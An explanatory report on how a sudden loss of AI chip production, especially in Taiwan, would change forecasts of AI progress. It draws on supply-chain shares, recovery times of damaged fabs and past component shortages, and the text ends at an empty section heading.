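# How a sudden loss of chip production or computing capacity would change forecasts of AI progress

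## How AI chips are made and why forecasts depend on them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI developers install hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. The computing power the chips supply for training, testing and running AI systems is usually called *compute*, and it is measured in operations or in equivalent chips. Most forecasts of AI progress assume that this supply will keep growing, as it has for more than a decade. Yet nearly all the most capable AI chips pass through factories in Taiwan, an island that has strong earthquakes and that China claims as its territory. A disaster there, a blockade, a war, or a campaign against data centres elsewhere could cut the supply abruptly, and the forecasts would then need redoing.

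### Why forecasts rest on compute

Developers use compute to train models, do research and serve users. A training run adjusts billions of numbers inside a model as it processes data, and a larger model with more data needs more operations. Larger runs have produced more capable models regularly enough that researchers fit curves to the relationship. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of concentration in the AI supply chain, cites an estimate that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era. Before a developer commits to a large run, its researchers try new methods in many smaller ones, and the number of chips limits how many ideas they can test at once. Once a model is on sale, every answer also uses compute, and the income helps pay for more chips.

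Compute also appeals to forecasters because they can count it and because the capacity to produce it changes slowly. Chip factories take years to build and companies publish their spending plans, so analysts can project chip supply two or three years ahead with more confidence than they can predict when a new idea will arrive. *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls compute the main physical input to AI. Better algorithms draw more ability from the same hardware, but forecasters disagree about how far they could make up for a shortage of chips.

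Two well-known forecasts rely on continued growth in computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. It then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to project when somebody could afford that many. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relies on a projection that the world's AI compute would grow about tenfold between early 2025 and the end of 2027. In Cotra's method, a sudden loss of chips would raise the price of compute and limit how much anyone could buy. In *AI 2027*, it would disrupt the compute growth on which the scenario's pace depends.

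### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips with specialised software, then send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. AI developers have begun to use it directly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, OpenAI turned to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first in-house chip, which it designed with Broadcom.

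The foundry makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, in a factory called a fab. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, add new material and clean the surface, then repeat the process for each layer, through many hundreds of steps in all. AI chips need the finest patterns. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, the processes now used for data-centre AI chips include those called 3, 4 and 5 nanometres (names for generations of technology, the smaller the newer), and a fab that runs them needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds those machines. A large share of the chemicals comes from Japan. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American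 chip industry, found that Japan is home to at least three of the leading suppliers in several segments of the materials market.

ECIA, a trade body for electronic components, says that chips take 12 weeks to manufacture on average, and complex chips take more than six months. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its capacity target for 3-nanometre chips to 165,000 wafers a month. At 12 weeks per wafer, production lines running at that rate would hold about 450,000 unfinished wafers at any moment, including wafers for phone chips as well as AI chips.

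A sudden stop can ruin much of that work. If the power fails, wafers in a furnace or an etching chamber get too much or too little treatment, and engineers can seldom repeat the step. Wafers waiting between machines spoil more slowly, but many steps must follow the previous one within hours because bare surfaces oxidise or collect contamination. Once the air filters stop, the clean room also gets dirty. An earthquake can also crack wafers and knock machines out of alignment. Replacements for the ruined wafers have to go through the whole sequence from the beginning, so a one-day stop can leave a gap in deliveries months later.

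The processor also needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips wired together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, sets them side by side on a base that carries the dense wiring that connects them. American production depends on Taiwan for this step. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an analyst's essay from early 2026, points out that chips from the fabs in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. If the packaging lines were lost, working processors from one country could not be joined to working memory from another.

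Other companies then mount the packaged chips on boards, fit the boards into servers and racks, and add networking and cooling. Taiwanese firms are prominent at this stage too. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and names the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec among the partners for AMD's rival system, Helios. Several of these firms also run plants in Mexico and elsewhere, so the location of a firm's headquarters doesn't reliably show which of its assembly lines a crisis would stop.

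The last step is installing the racks, which need a building, cooling and a grid connection. If power limits growth more than chip supply does, chips sit in warehouses and a short interruption of production might have almost no effect. Akimitsu leans towards that view, noting that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for its grid connection. The United States has a disproportionate share of AI data centres. But Stratechery quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying in January 2026 that customers had told him they had arranged their power and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". A later report from the market-research firm TrendForce, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), supports Wei, describing TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines as fully booked. With so little slack, a halt in production would probably affect data centres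 soon after the chips already in transit ran out.

### Where each step takes place

The table gives recent shares for each step. Some shares count factories by location and others count companies by headquarters, which matters for firms such as Micron. The OECD's wafer figures are in millions per month, converted to the older 8-inch size.

| Step | Leading shares | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
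| Chip design, all types | US companies 51% | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| AI chips sold | One company (Nvidia) about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking equipment, by headquarters | US 47%, Japan 26%, EU 18% | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Logic chips below 20 nm, by site | Taiwan 1.55, US 0.84, China 0.39 | September 2025 | OECD |
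| Ordinary memory, by site | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 | September 2025 | OECD |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three makers about 57% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| All packaging and testing, by site | China and Taiwan together nearly 60% | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Primary gallium | China about 99% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

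### Taiwan's share of all chips, leading-edge chips and AI chips

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chip production range from 18% to 92%, mostly because they count different things. Taiwan had 18% of the world's fab capacity for all chips in 2022, compared with 24% for mainland China, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. Such totals can mislead because they count a wafer of simple power switches the same as a wafer of AI processors. China had over 26% of foundry capacity in 2025 but only about 6% of device revenue, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026*.

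The often-repeated figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity comes from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group. It covers only capacity below 10 nanometres, and South Korea held the other 8%. Akimitsu still used the figure for leading-edge fabrication in 2026, although Varadarajan and colleagues, writing partly for the same association, had already put the 2022 split at 69% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea.

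Taiwan's share is lower still under looser definitions of advanced chips. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) put Taiwan's share of foundry capacity at 16 nanometres and below at 66%, and projected 55% by 2027; SemiMedia reports a TrendForce projection of about 55% by 2030. But these thresholds are well behind the newest process, 2 nanometres, which TSMC is bringing into production at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Taiwan could therefore lose much of its share at 16 nanometres and below without AI developers depending on it any less.

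The share is higher for AI chips. Neither the OECD nor Varadarajan and colleagues count them separately, so the share has to be estimated from which companies make them and where. According to Epoch AI, TSMC in Taiwan handles nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging, and the table's 90% figure for advanced packaging is consistent with this. The main exceptions are the chips that Chinese foundries make for Chinese developers and, at the fabrication step only, the wafers from Arizona. Roughly nine-tenths is a better starting point for a forecast than either 18% or 69%, though it is an inference and not accurate to the percentage point.

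Revenue shares can also confuse, because they don't measure how many AI chips come from Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on a Taiwanese government site, puts the island's share of the foundry market at over 78%. Zeng expects TSMC's share to be only 44% in 2026, using a broader definition that includes companies manufacturing their own non-memory chips.

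### Stock, flow and four kinds of loss

The *compute stock* is all the AI chips installed and working at a given moment. The *compute flow* is the new AI chips added in a given period. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the year's flow, minus the chips that fail or retire.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world has 10 million AI chips, would add 10 million over the coming year, and retires none. If deliveries stop at midyear, it ends the year with 15 million chips instead of 20 million, which is still 50% more than it started with. The share of computing capacity lost is somewhat larger than the share of chips lost, because the newest chips are the most powerful. Analysts therefore convert counts of different chip models into equivalents of one standard chip.

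How a disruption acts on these quantities depends on what exactly goes wrong:

- Chip production stops, because an earthquake or a war damages the fabs. Chips that have already left the fab go on through packaging and assembly for some weeks, and then the flow dries up. Full order books leave little room for other lines to take over, and Wei puts the time to build a new fab at two to three years.
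- Fabs make chips that cannot leave. Under a blockade the lines may keep running while finished chips pile up in Taiwan. The flow to the rest of the world stops sooner than after an earthquake, since packaged chips are stuck as well, but the backlog can ship once the blockade ends. If memory, chemicals or fuel cannot get in, production stops too.
- An input such as gas, electricity or helium runs short. The flow may shrink only partly, depending on reserves and on who gets priority.
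- Attacks or accidents destroy installed chips. Only this reduces the stock directly. Continuing production can replace the losses, unless something has cut the flow as well.

Price is a poor warning of an input shortage. In Akimitsu's framework, a 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by θ per cent, where θ is the input's share of that cost:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Here C is the cost of making one unit and p is the price of the input. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip that needs it, multiplying its price by ten would add about 0.9% to the cost, and the chipmaker would pay it. But a chipmaker that can't get gallium at any price, and has no substitute, can't make that kind of chip. Makers of AI chips earn high profits, so they can outbid other buyers for whatever is left of a scarce input. This protects them well against a partial shortage but hardly at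 all against a complete one.

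## How long damaged chip factories took to recover

Earthquakes, fires and a winter storm have stopped large chip factories several times since 1999. Company statements give recovery times for most of these factories, ranging from two days to more than half a year. The times differ partly because they are measured to different points in the recovery. A company may announce a restart when the first wafers enter the line, full capacity when all the machines work again, and full recovery when customers receive the usual number of chips, which can be weeks or months later.

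### Fabs that lost power but kept their machines

A magnitude 7.6 earthquake on 21 September 1999 halted production at Hsinchu, which then had 28 fabs. Taiwan made only about 10% of the world's chips by value at the time, according to Computerworld (1999), although The Independent put its share of graphics chips at more than 80%. TSMC's buildings, water pipes and wiring withstood the shaking, but the fabs had no grid power because the earthquake had wrecked a substation in central Taiwan that supplied the north. TSMC (1999) reported that standby power let it shut down its equipment in an orderly way, but production needed the full supply.

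According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and all of it on the fifth, when its wafer output reached 20% of normal. Output was at 90% by the eighth day. TSMC (1999) was slightly more cautious, saying on 27 September that it expected to reach 80% three days later. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, needed 11 days, and its spokesman told the Taipei Times (1999) that the power cut had slowed it down. UMC expected to lose 25% of its September sales and 12.5% of its October sales, although its fabs were running normally by October.

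This quick recovery depended heavily on the power grid. Newspapers had quoted TSMC's president, F.C. Tseng, as predicting a much longer disruption, but the company replied that he was describing a worst case in which full power did not return in time.

Loss of power and water did more harm in Texas in February 2021. During a freeze, the state government ordered chipmakers to halt, and Samsung's fab in Austin stopped in the middle of the month. The stoppage ended on 2 March, according to a TrendForce note reposted by TechPowerUp (2021). Samsung said that the plant had reached 90% of normal production on 31 March, about six weeks after it stopped, and that the stoppage had affected some 71,000 wafers (Kim Bo-eun, 2021). NXP, a Dutch company that makes many chips for cars, shut two Austin fabs on 15 February. Its staff could not safely return to the clean rooms until 27 February, and NXP (2021)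 announced on 11 March that operations had begun to resume.

TSMC waited five days for full power in 1999, whereas NXP waited 12 days for its utilities and then had to repair storm damage. That probably explains much of the difference in their recovery times. However, Samsung lost six weeks without an earthquake or a fire.

### Fabs that lost machines and clean rooms

Recovery took longer where the equipment itself was damaged. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas has a factory at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Before the earthquake of 11 March 2011, one of its two fabs made 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small chips that control engines and brakes. Matsuo (2015), in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*, reports that the earthquake brought down walls and ceilings and partly or wholly destroyed hundreds of precision machines. A badly damaged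 substation nearby also left the site short of power. On 21 March, Renesas expected to need six months to restart mass production.

Renesas's Naka factory resumed mass production on 1 June 2011, less than three months after the earthquake. Carmakers, electronics companies, toolmakers and builders had sent up to 2,500 people a day, who worked around the clock, and test wafers had entered the line on 23 April. Renesas (2011) expected shipments to return to their pre-earthquake level by the end of September, but that forecast included chips from the company's other factories and from outside foundries. According to Matsuo, Renesas planned for these to provide half of Naka's former capacity by October, so the forecast does not show that Naka itself would recover by September.

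Ten years later, a fire did nearly as much damage to Naka's other fab. It broke out in a copper-plating machine on 19 March 2021 and affected 23 machines. Soot contaminated the clean room, though about three-quarters of the unfinished wafers survived, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021). Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) projected 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May, but the fab did not reach 100% until 24 June. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) projected that shipments would not catch up until the third week of July, four months after the fire.

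SK Hynix's fab at Wuxi in China had followed a similar course in 2013. It made about 15% of the world's DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, when a fire started in a deposition machine on 4 September. The fab's two halves had separate clean rooms, and the undamaged half reopened three days later. Miyoung Kim's Reuters report, *SK Hynix says operations partly resumed at fire-hit China plant*, cited a source who said the company would probably resume operations within two or three weeks. The memory analyst Jim Handy was more sceptical, pointing out that the company's second statement, which said full recovery would have to wait for replacement equipment, seemed to contradict an earlier assurance that the fire would not materially affect production.

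A fire at SK Hynix's Wuxi fab stopped production for a month, and world DRAM supply fell 10% in a single month (Kuo, 2013, *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January*). Wuxi's capacity recovered to 30,000 wafers a month in October and 70,000 in November, with targets of 100,000 for December and the full 130,000 for January. The fab recovered this quickly partly because SK Hynix moved machines there from one of its Korean fabs. In the meantime, the company also switched Korean lines from storage chips to DRAM. Wuxi returned to full production in the first quarter of 2014 (AFP, 2014, *SK Hynix posts Q1 surge in net profit*).

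First estimates were wrong in both directions. Renesas recovered three months earlier than it forecast in 2011, but more than three weeks later than it forecast in 2021. The Wuxi factory took more than four months, compared with early estimates of a few weeks. Forecasters should give little weight to the recovery date a company announces in the first days after an accident.

Preparation seems to speed recovery, but it is hard to tell by how much. Toshiba needed 80 days to regain its normal operating rate after an earthquake in 2011, 36 days after one in 2022 and 35 days after one in 2024, each time at a different plant, according to its paper on disaster planning (Toshiba 2025). The company credits better supports for ducts and ceilings, stocks of spare parts and automatic shutdown of machines at the first tremor. But weaker shaking might explain most of the improvement, since the ground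 acceleration measured at the plants was 827 gal in 2011 (gravity is about 980 gal) and only 304 and 341 gal in the later earthquakes. Naka regained full capacity in three days after an earthquake in November 2016 and in ten days after another in March 2022, but those earthquakes were also far smaller than the one in 2011.

### Leading-edge fabs in 2024 and 2025

When a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, the island was making an estimated 80% to 90% of the world's highest-end chips, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC evacuated some fabs and briefly stopped work. Within ten hours, 70% of its equipment was ready for production again, and more than 80% at new sites such as Fab 18, according to the South China Morning Post. The company found no damage to its EUV machines. All its fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3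 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). Taiwan's memory makers took until 8 April to return to normal, and TrendForce's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production* (2024) estimated the loss at no more than 1% of the quarter's DRAM output.

The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker than the one the year before, at magnitude 6.4, but it cost TSMC more: NT$5.3 billion after insurance, against about NT$3 billion. The loss was slightly more than half a day's revenue at January's rate. The epicentre was much closer to the fabs at Tainan. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwanese newspapers, reported that TSMC had largely resumed normal production by 23 January. Fab 18, which makes 3- and 5-nanometre chips, was fully running that day, but it was still unclear when the older Fab 14 would be. The same newspapers reported 25,000 to 30,000 damaged wafers at Fab 18. TSMC (2025) said only that it had scrapped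 "a certain number", and left its forecast for the year unchanged.

TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* reports that another earthquake, on 27 December 2025, had a negligible effect on the quarter's output. Events of this size hardly matter for forecasts of AI progress, because a loss of two or three days' production is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in chip deliveries.

### Recovery times compared

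Times in the table are in days from the event. A dash means the sources named in the row give no figure. The shares cover different products, so they can't be used to rank the events by size.

| Event | World output affected | First restart | Full or nearly full output | What set the pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | Taiwan: about 10% of chips by value | TSMC at 20% on day 5 | TSMC 90% on day 8; UMC 100% after 11 days | Grid power | Computerworld; Semiconductor Digest; Taipei Times |
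| Naka earthquake, 2011 | 20% of automotive microcontrollers | Test wafers day 43, mass production day 82 | Shipments after 6½ months (expected), with help from other fabs | Building, power, machines, requalification | Matsuo; Renesas |
| Wuxi fire, 2013 | About 15% of DRAM | Undamaged half 3 days; damaged half about a month | About 4½ months (expected) | Clean room, replacement machines | *SK Hynix posts Q1 surge in net profit*; Handy; Kuo |
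| Texas freeze, Samsung, 2021 | – | About 2 weeks | 90% after about 6 weeks | Power and water | TechPowerUp; Kim Bo-eun |
| Texas freeze, NXP, 2021 | – | 24 days | – | Utilities, repairs, recalibration | NXP |
| Naka fire, 2021 | – | 29 days | 97 days; shipments about 4 months (expected) | Clean room, replacement machines | Renesas; Renesas |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | 80–90% of highest-end chips | 70% of TSMC's machines in 10 hours | 3 days | Inspection | Fortune; South China Morning Post; TrendForce |
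| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | – | – | About 2 days; one older fab uncertain | Inspection, scrapped wafers | TrendForce |

A forecast of chip supply needs the total output lost more than it needs the date of full recovery. A simple estimate is

L = D₀ + (1 − u) × D₁

where L is the loss in days of normal output, D₀ is the number of days at a complete stop, D₁ is the length of the climb back, and u is the average share of normal output during the climb. After the 2021 fire, Naka stood still for 29 days and then took 68 days to go from about 10% to 100%. If it climbed at a steady rate, u was about 0.55, and the fab lost 29 + 0.45 × 68, or about 60 days of output. For Wuxi, Kuo's monthly figures imply a shortfall of 190,000 wafers from October to December, which is about a month and a half of normal production, and September would add up to one month more. So a fab that takes three to five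 months to recover fully may lose only two months or so of output, before counting what other factories make in its place.

### Why a restart is slow

A chip factory that looks intact from the outside can still be weeks away from making a chip. Much of the recovery work has to be done one step at a time.

1. Engineers make the building safe. At Naka in 2021 builders reinforced the beams inside the clean room before other repairs could finish.
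2. Power, air and water return. With a quarter of its normal electricity in 1999, TSMC ran the exhausts, some of the air conditioning and part of the plant that purifies water, according to TSMC (1999). Exhaust comes early because the ducts carry away dangerous gases, and machines that use those gases cannot run without them. Toshiba spent 21 days repairing ducts in 2024, partly because the earthquake struck on New Year's Day and workers were hard to find.
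3. Crews clean the clean room. They replace the filters in the ceiling and remove soot and dust.
4. Technicians check the gas lines, then inspect and recalibrate every machine. Shaking breaks the quartz tubes inside furnaces and can damage the parts of a lithography machine that position the wafer. Many of the specialists work for the toolmakers, whose engineers began arriving at TSMC within days of the 1999 earthquake.
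5. The company replaces what it cannot repair. Installing new machines normally takes four to six weeks after delivery, according to Kuo; SK Hynix aimed for three.
6. Staff sort the unfinished wafers into those that can continue and those that they must scrap.
7. The fab makes test wafers and proves that they match the old quality. At Naka in 2011, 39 days passed between the first test wafers and mass production. Carmakers and their suppliers also certify the production lines that make their chips, which limits changes to machines and recipes, and Matsuo cites an argument that this lengthened the recovery.
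8. New wafers work their way through the line. Naka needed about two months for this, so wafers that started in June became chips in August.

The steps overlap, but the slowest repair holds up the rest. Each wafer passes through many kinds of machine, and the kind with the least working capacity limits the whole line. Naka had seven copper-plating machines before the 2021 fire and four afterwards. If full output required all seven, the line could have run at no more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of its old rate, even if every other machine worked. This is why a fire that affects 23 machines can hold back a whole fab for three months, and why output rises in jumps as particular machines arrive.

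Toshiba found that the bottleneck moved during its recoveries, for example from pipes and ducts to furnace parts. In 2022 it restored most of its machines within about two weeks but took 36 days to reach its normal rate because it was waiting for quartz. It had spare parts at other sites, but checking that each one matched the damaged machine took a long time. The company has since built a shared database of parts and enlarged its stocks.

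### How far the record applies to a larger loss

Disruptions to most of the world's leading-edge chip production have been mild. The severe cases affected a modest share of world output, and nobody has yet had to rebuild several advanced fabs at once. The nearest precedent is the 1999 earthquake, which interrupted most of the world's graphics-chip supply, but power was back within a week and the machines survived.

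The published recovery times also leave out production lines that never reopened. After the 2011 earthquake, Toshiba abandoned its old small-wafer line and concentrated on a newer one, so its 80-day recovery time covers only the newer line. An owner facing much heavier damage might abandon a whole fab.

The damage from a war over Taiwan could differ from that in every case in the table. Strikes or fighting might wreck most of the machines in a fab, whereas the 2021 fire affected 23. TSMC's EUV machines came through the 2024 earthquake unharmed, so that recovery doesn't show how long ASML would take to replace dozens of them. Renesas also assumed a stable power supply and no further damage from aftershocks when it set its 2011 schedule. In a war, the grid might stay down for months and a repaired fab could be hit again.

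Outside help would be scarcer too. After the 2021 fire, partner companies, equipment makers, materials suppliers and builders sent Renesas up to 1,600 people a day (Renesas, 2021). *After the Quake, an Outsized Hit to the Japanese Economy* (Kordunsky, 2017) describes how even competitors diverted equipment to Naka in 2011. Matsuo credits the joint effort with cutting the time to restart from six months to three, which suggests that a fab working alone might take twice as long. That is a rough guide at best, because some of the gain came from better information. Renesas had already moved its target from September to July by 28 March, and it attributed the new date mainly to an inspection that found the clean room usable.

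Help also depends on the damage being local. Toshiba observed that other companies could support it effectively in 2022 because that earthquake had done limited damage elsewhere. If ten fabs needed the same lithography engineers and furnace parts, some would have to wait until others were repaired. SK Hynix repaired Wuxi with machines from Korea, and Renesas sent work to other foundries, including TSMC. If TSMC's own fabs were damaged, there would be much less spare equipment and capacity to borrow. However, AI chips earn far more than car chips, so governments and customers would spend heavily to speed up repairs, and TSMC has years of practice in restarting after earthquakes. Even heavy spending would not be enough to quickly train thousands of specialists or build machines that only one company knows how to make.

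Past recoveries are most useful for forecasting events that leave the fabs standing. If a blockade cut off power or supplies and then ended, with machines intact and engineers able to travel, the 1999 and Texas cases suggest that fabs would regain most output in one week to two months, plus the time for new wafers to pass through the line. For a serious fire at one advanced fab, three to six months is a reasonable starting estimate. If a war destroyed fabs, the six months or more at Naka in 2011 is better treated as a minimum, and a forecaster would do better to start from the time needed to build and equip a new fab.

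## What past shortages did to prices and how buyers found substitutes

While a factory stands idle, its customers use up their stocks, bid for whatever other suppliers have, and redesign their products to do without the missing part. These responses determine how much the lost output affects them. In some past shortages, they made up for the loss of half the world's supply of an input, but in one they were not enough to protect a large company from the effects of a ten-minute fire.

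### The Thai floods of 2011

The best-documented loss of a large share of a computer component's supply involved hard drives. Floods in Thailand shut about 45% of the industry's assembly capacity from mid-October 2011 to February 2012, along with most of its parts suppliers, according to the *Form 10-K* (2012) of Western Digital, one of the largest drive makers. The company estimated that the industry shipped about 119 million drives in the last quarter of 2011, 32% fewer than in the previous quarter. Normal demand would have been 180 million, according to CRN's *Western Digital Restarts Thailand Hard Drive Production Earlier Than Expected*.

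The average price of a hard disk drive rose from $51 to $66, or 29%, and was still $66 in the first quarter of 2012, according to figures from the research firm IHS cited in Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012). The average price therefore rose roughly 1% for each 1% of supply lost. The price of any given drive under contract probably rose less than the average, because data centres, which buy expensive drives, got a larger share of the remaining supply. Over 2011 as a whole, shipments to data centres and other enterprise customers grew 17% while shipments of desktop drives fell 13%.

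Buyers without contracts paid far more. *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month* (mrb, 2011) recorded increases of 30% to 180% at the online shop Newegg, depending on the model. Backblaze, an online backup company that filled more than 50 terabytes of new drives a day, reported in *Farming Hard Drives* that the price of its usual 3-terabyte drive rose from $129 to $349 in two weeks. HP, Apple and Dell had bought up the internal drives for their own computers, but shops still sold 3-terabyte external drives for $169. Backblaze's staff, friends and relatives bought those, often two at a time because shops limited purchases, and took the drives out of their cases.

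Backblaze later worked out how much it had saved by doing this and by switching brands. It spent $2.31 million on drives between October 2011 and September 2013. It would have spent $2.92 million if it had stuck to its usual model, and $1.78 million if prices had kept falling as they did before the flood. Backblaze therefore avoided a little over half of the extra cost by using substitutes.

Drive output recovered much faster than prices. Quarterly figures from IHS imply that over three quarters the industry shipped about 90 million fewer drives than it would have at its pre-flood rate, a loss of only about half a quarter's output. IHS expected shipments to pass the pre-flood level in the third quarter of 2012, but Backblaze could not buy drives at its pre-flood price per gigabyte until September 2013. IHS attributed the high prices to mergers, which had left two companies with 85% of the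 market, and to long-term contracts in which PC makers had accepted prices about 20% above the pre-flood level. *A Year After Thailand Flooding, Hard Drive Prices Remain High*, a Slashdot post by crookedvulture, reports that desktop drives cost 35% more a year after the flood than before it, while notebook drives were slightly cheaper. The flood explains the initial jump in prices, but probably not why they stayed high for most of the second year.

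Western Digital made about 60% of its drives in Thailand before the 2011 flood. Its Bang Pa-in plant was under six feet of water from 15 October. Crews pumped the water out by 17 November, power returned on 26 November, and one building was making drives again within days, the trade magazine CIO reported. Chee Wai and Wongsurawat (2013), in *Crisis management*, call this a 46-day recovery and attribute it to leadership, plenty of cash, outside support and alternative supplies. Their evidence comes from interviews with the company's own recovery staff, and the 46 days cover only the time to the first restart. Western Digital did not expect to regain full capacity until the quarter ending in September 2012, almost a year after the flood. It also extended production of sliders, the parts that carry a drive's magnetic heads, to Malaysia.

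Western Digital shipped 45% fewer drives in the last quarter of 2011 than a year earlier, but its gross margin rose from 19.2% to 32.5%. Shipments rose from 28.5 million to 44.2 million the next quarter, according to APH Networks (2012), though that quarter's results included HGST, a rival that Western Digital bought in March.

Companies that made other computer parts also lost sales, because PC makers that couldn't get hard drives didn't need the other parts either. In October 2011 Intel's finance chief expected PC makers to get through the quarter with existing stocks and drives from other suppliers, according to the Associated Press's *Thailand flooding could affect PC supplies, prices* (2011). Intel later warned that the drive shortage could cut its quarterly revenue by about $1 billion.

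### Resin in 1993 and neon in 2022

On 4 July 1993 an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, which made about 60% of the epoxy resin used in the plastic housings of chips. Within about a week, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33, according to Tech Monitor. The explosion had not destroyed any memory chips. Other resin makers were running well below capacity and chipmakers had resin in their warehouses, so Tech Monitor attributed the price rise to panic. Large computer makers could wait because they had memory in stock, but small ones that built a few dozen machines a day could not.

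The worry had some basis. Tech Monitor reported that in August Sumitomo was still struggling to find replacement resin, most users had only one or two months' supply, and estimates of the time needed to restart the plant ran to six months or more. But the plant resumed production before the stocks ran out, and late in the year the American industry's trade group announced that the danger was over, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. The scare seems to have affected chipmakers' new orders, which fell from $112 for every $100 of chips shipped in July to $100 by October.

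In the neon shortage of 2022, supply was lost for longer. Deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before EUV, use lasers filled with a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Even the most advanced fabs use these machines for many layers of a chip. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified roughly half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Neon prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of it.

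The industry was already prepared because neon prices had also jumped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Laser makers had responded by cutting gas use and developing recycling equipment, while chipmakers had built up stocks and looked for other suppliers. During 2022, producers in China and South Korea increased their output, and in the autumn SK Hynix said Korean neon already met about 40% of its needs. Steelworks collect neon as a by-product when they separate air into its gases, so a new supplier needs to add equipment to an existing plant rather than open a mine. Neon, like gallium, is also such a small part of a chip's cost that chipmakers could simply pay more.

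### One fire and two phone makers

Lightning started a fire at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on 17 March 2000. Staff put it out within ten minutes, according to Mukherjee's *The spider's strategy* (2008), but smoke and water contaminated millions of chips, and the damage stopped production for months. Nokia and Ericsson, two of the largest makers of mobile phones, together bought 40% of the plant's output, according to Walker and Wilson.

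News of the fire reached Nokia's senior managers quickly. They booked spare capacity at other Philips plants and at other chipmakers, and had engineers redesign some phones to accept Japanese and American chips. Walker and Wilson found that Nokia lost no phone production. At Ericsson, the technician who heard about the fire did not tell any supervisors until early April. According to *Ericsson versus Nokia* (2008), Ericsson had also chosen to buy key parts from a single supplier, and by the time it looked for alternatives, Nokia had taken them. The same source puts Ericsson's lost sales at $400 million. Ericsson's own company history, *The problem with mobile phones*, estimates the shortfall at 7 million phones.

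Ericsson's handset division lost 2.29 billion kronor (about $255 million) in the second quarter of 2000, but its revenue grew 29%, and the company blamed the loss partly on a worse mix of products, according to CNNMoney (2000). It merged its phone business with Sony's the following year. Retellings often go too far in blaming the fire for driving Ericsson out of the phone business. After the fire, Ericsson changed how it bought parts and services. *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) reports that the company ran three factories of its own and used two contract manufacturers, although its volumes needed only one of each.

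Nokia succeeded partly by securing supply that Ericsson also needed. When spare capacity is limited, a quick buyer passes the shortage on to a slower one. This matters for AI forecasts because a leading developer that secures the last available chips protects its own progress without adding to the world's compute.

### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

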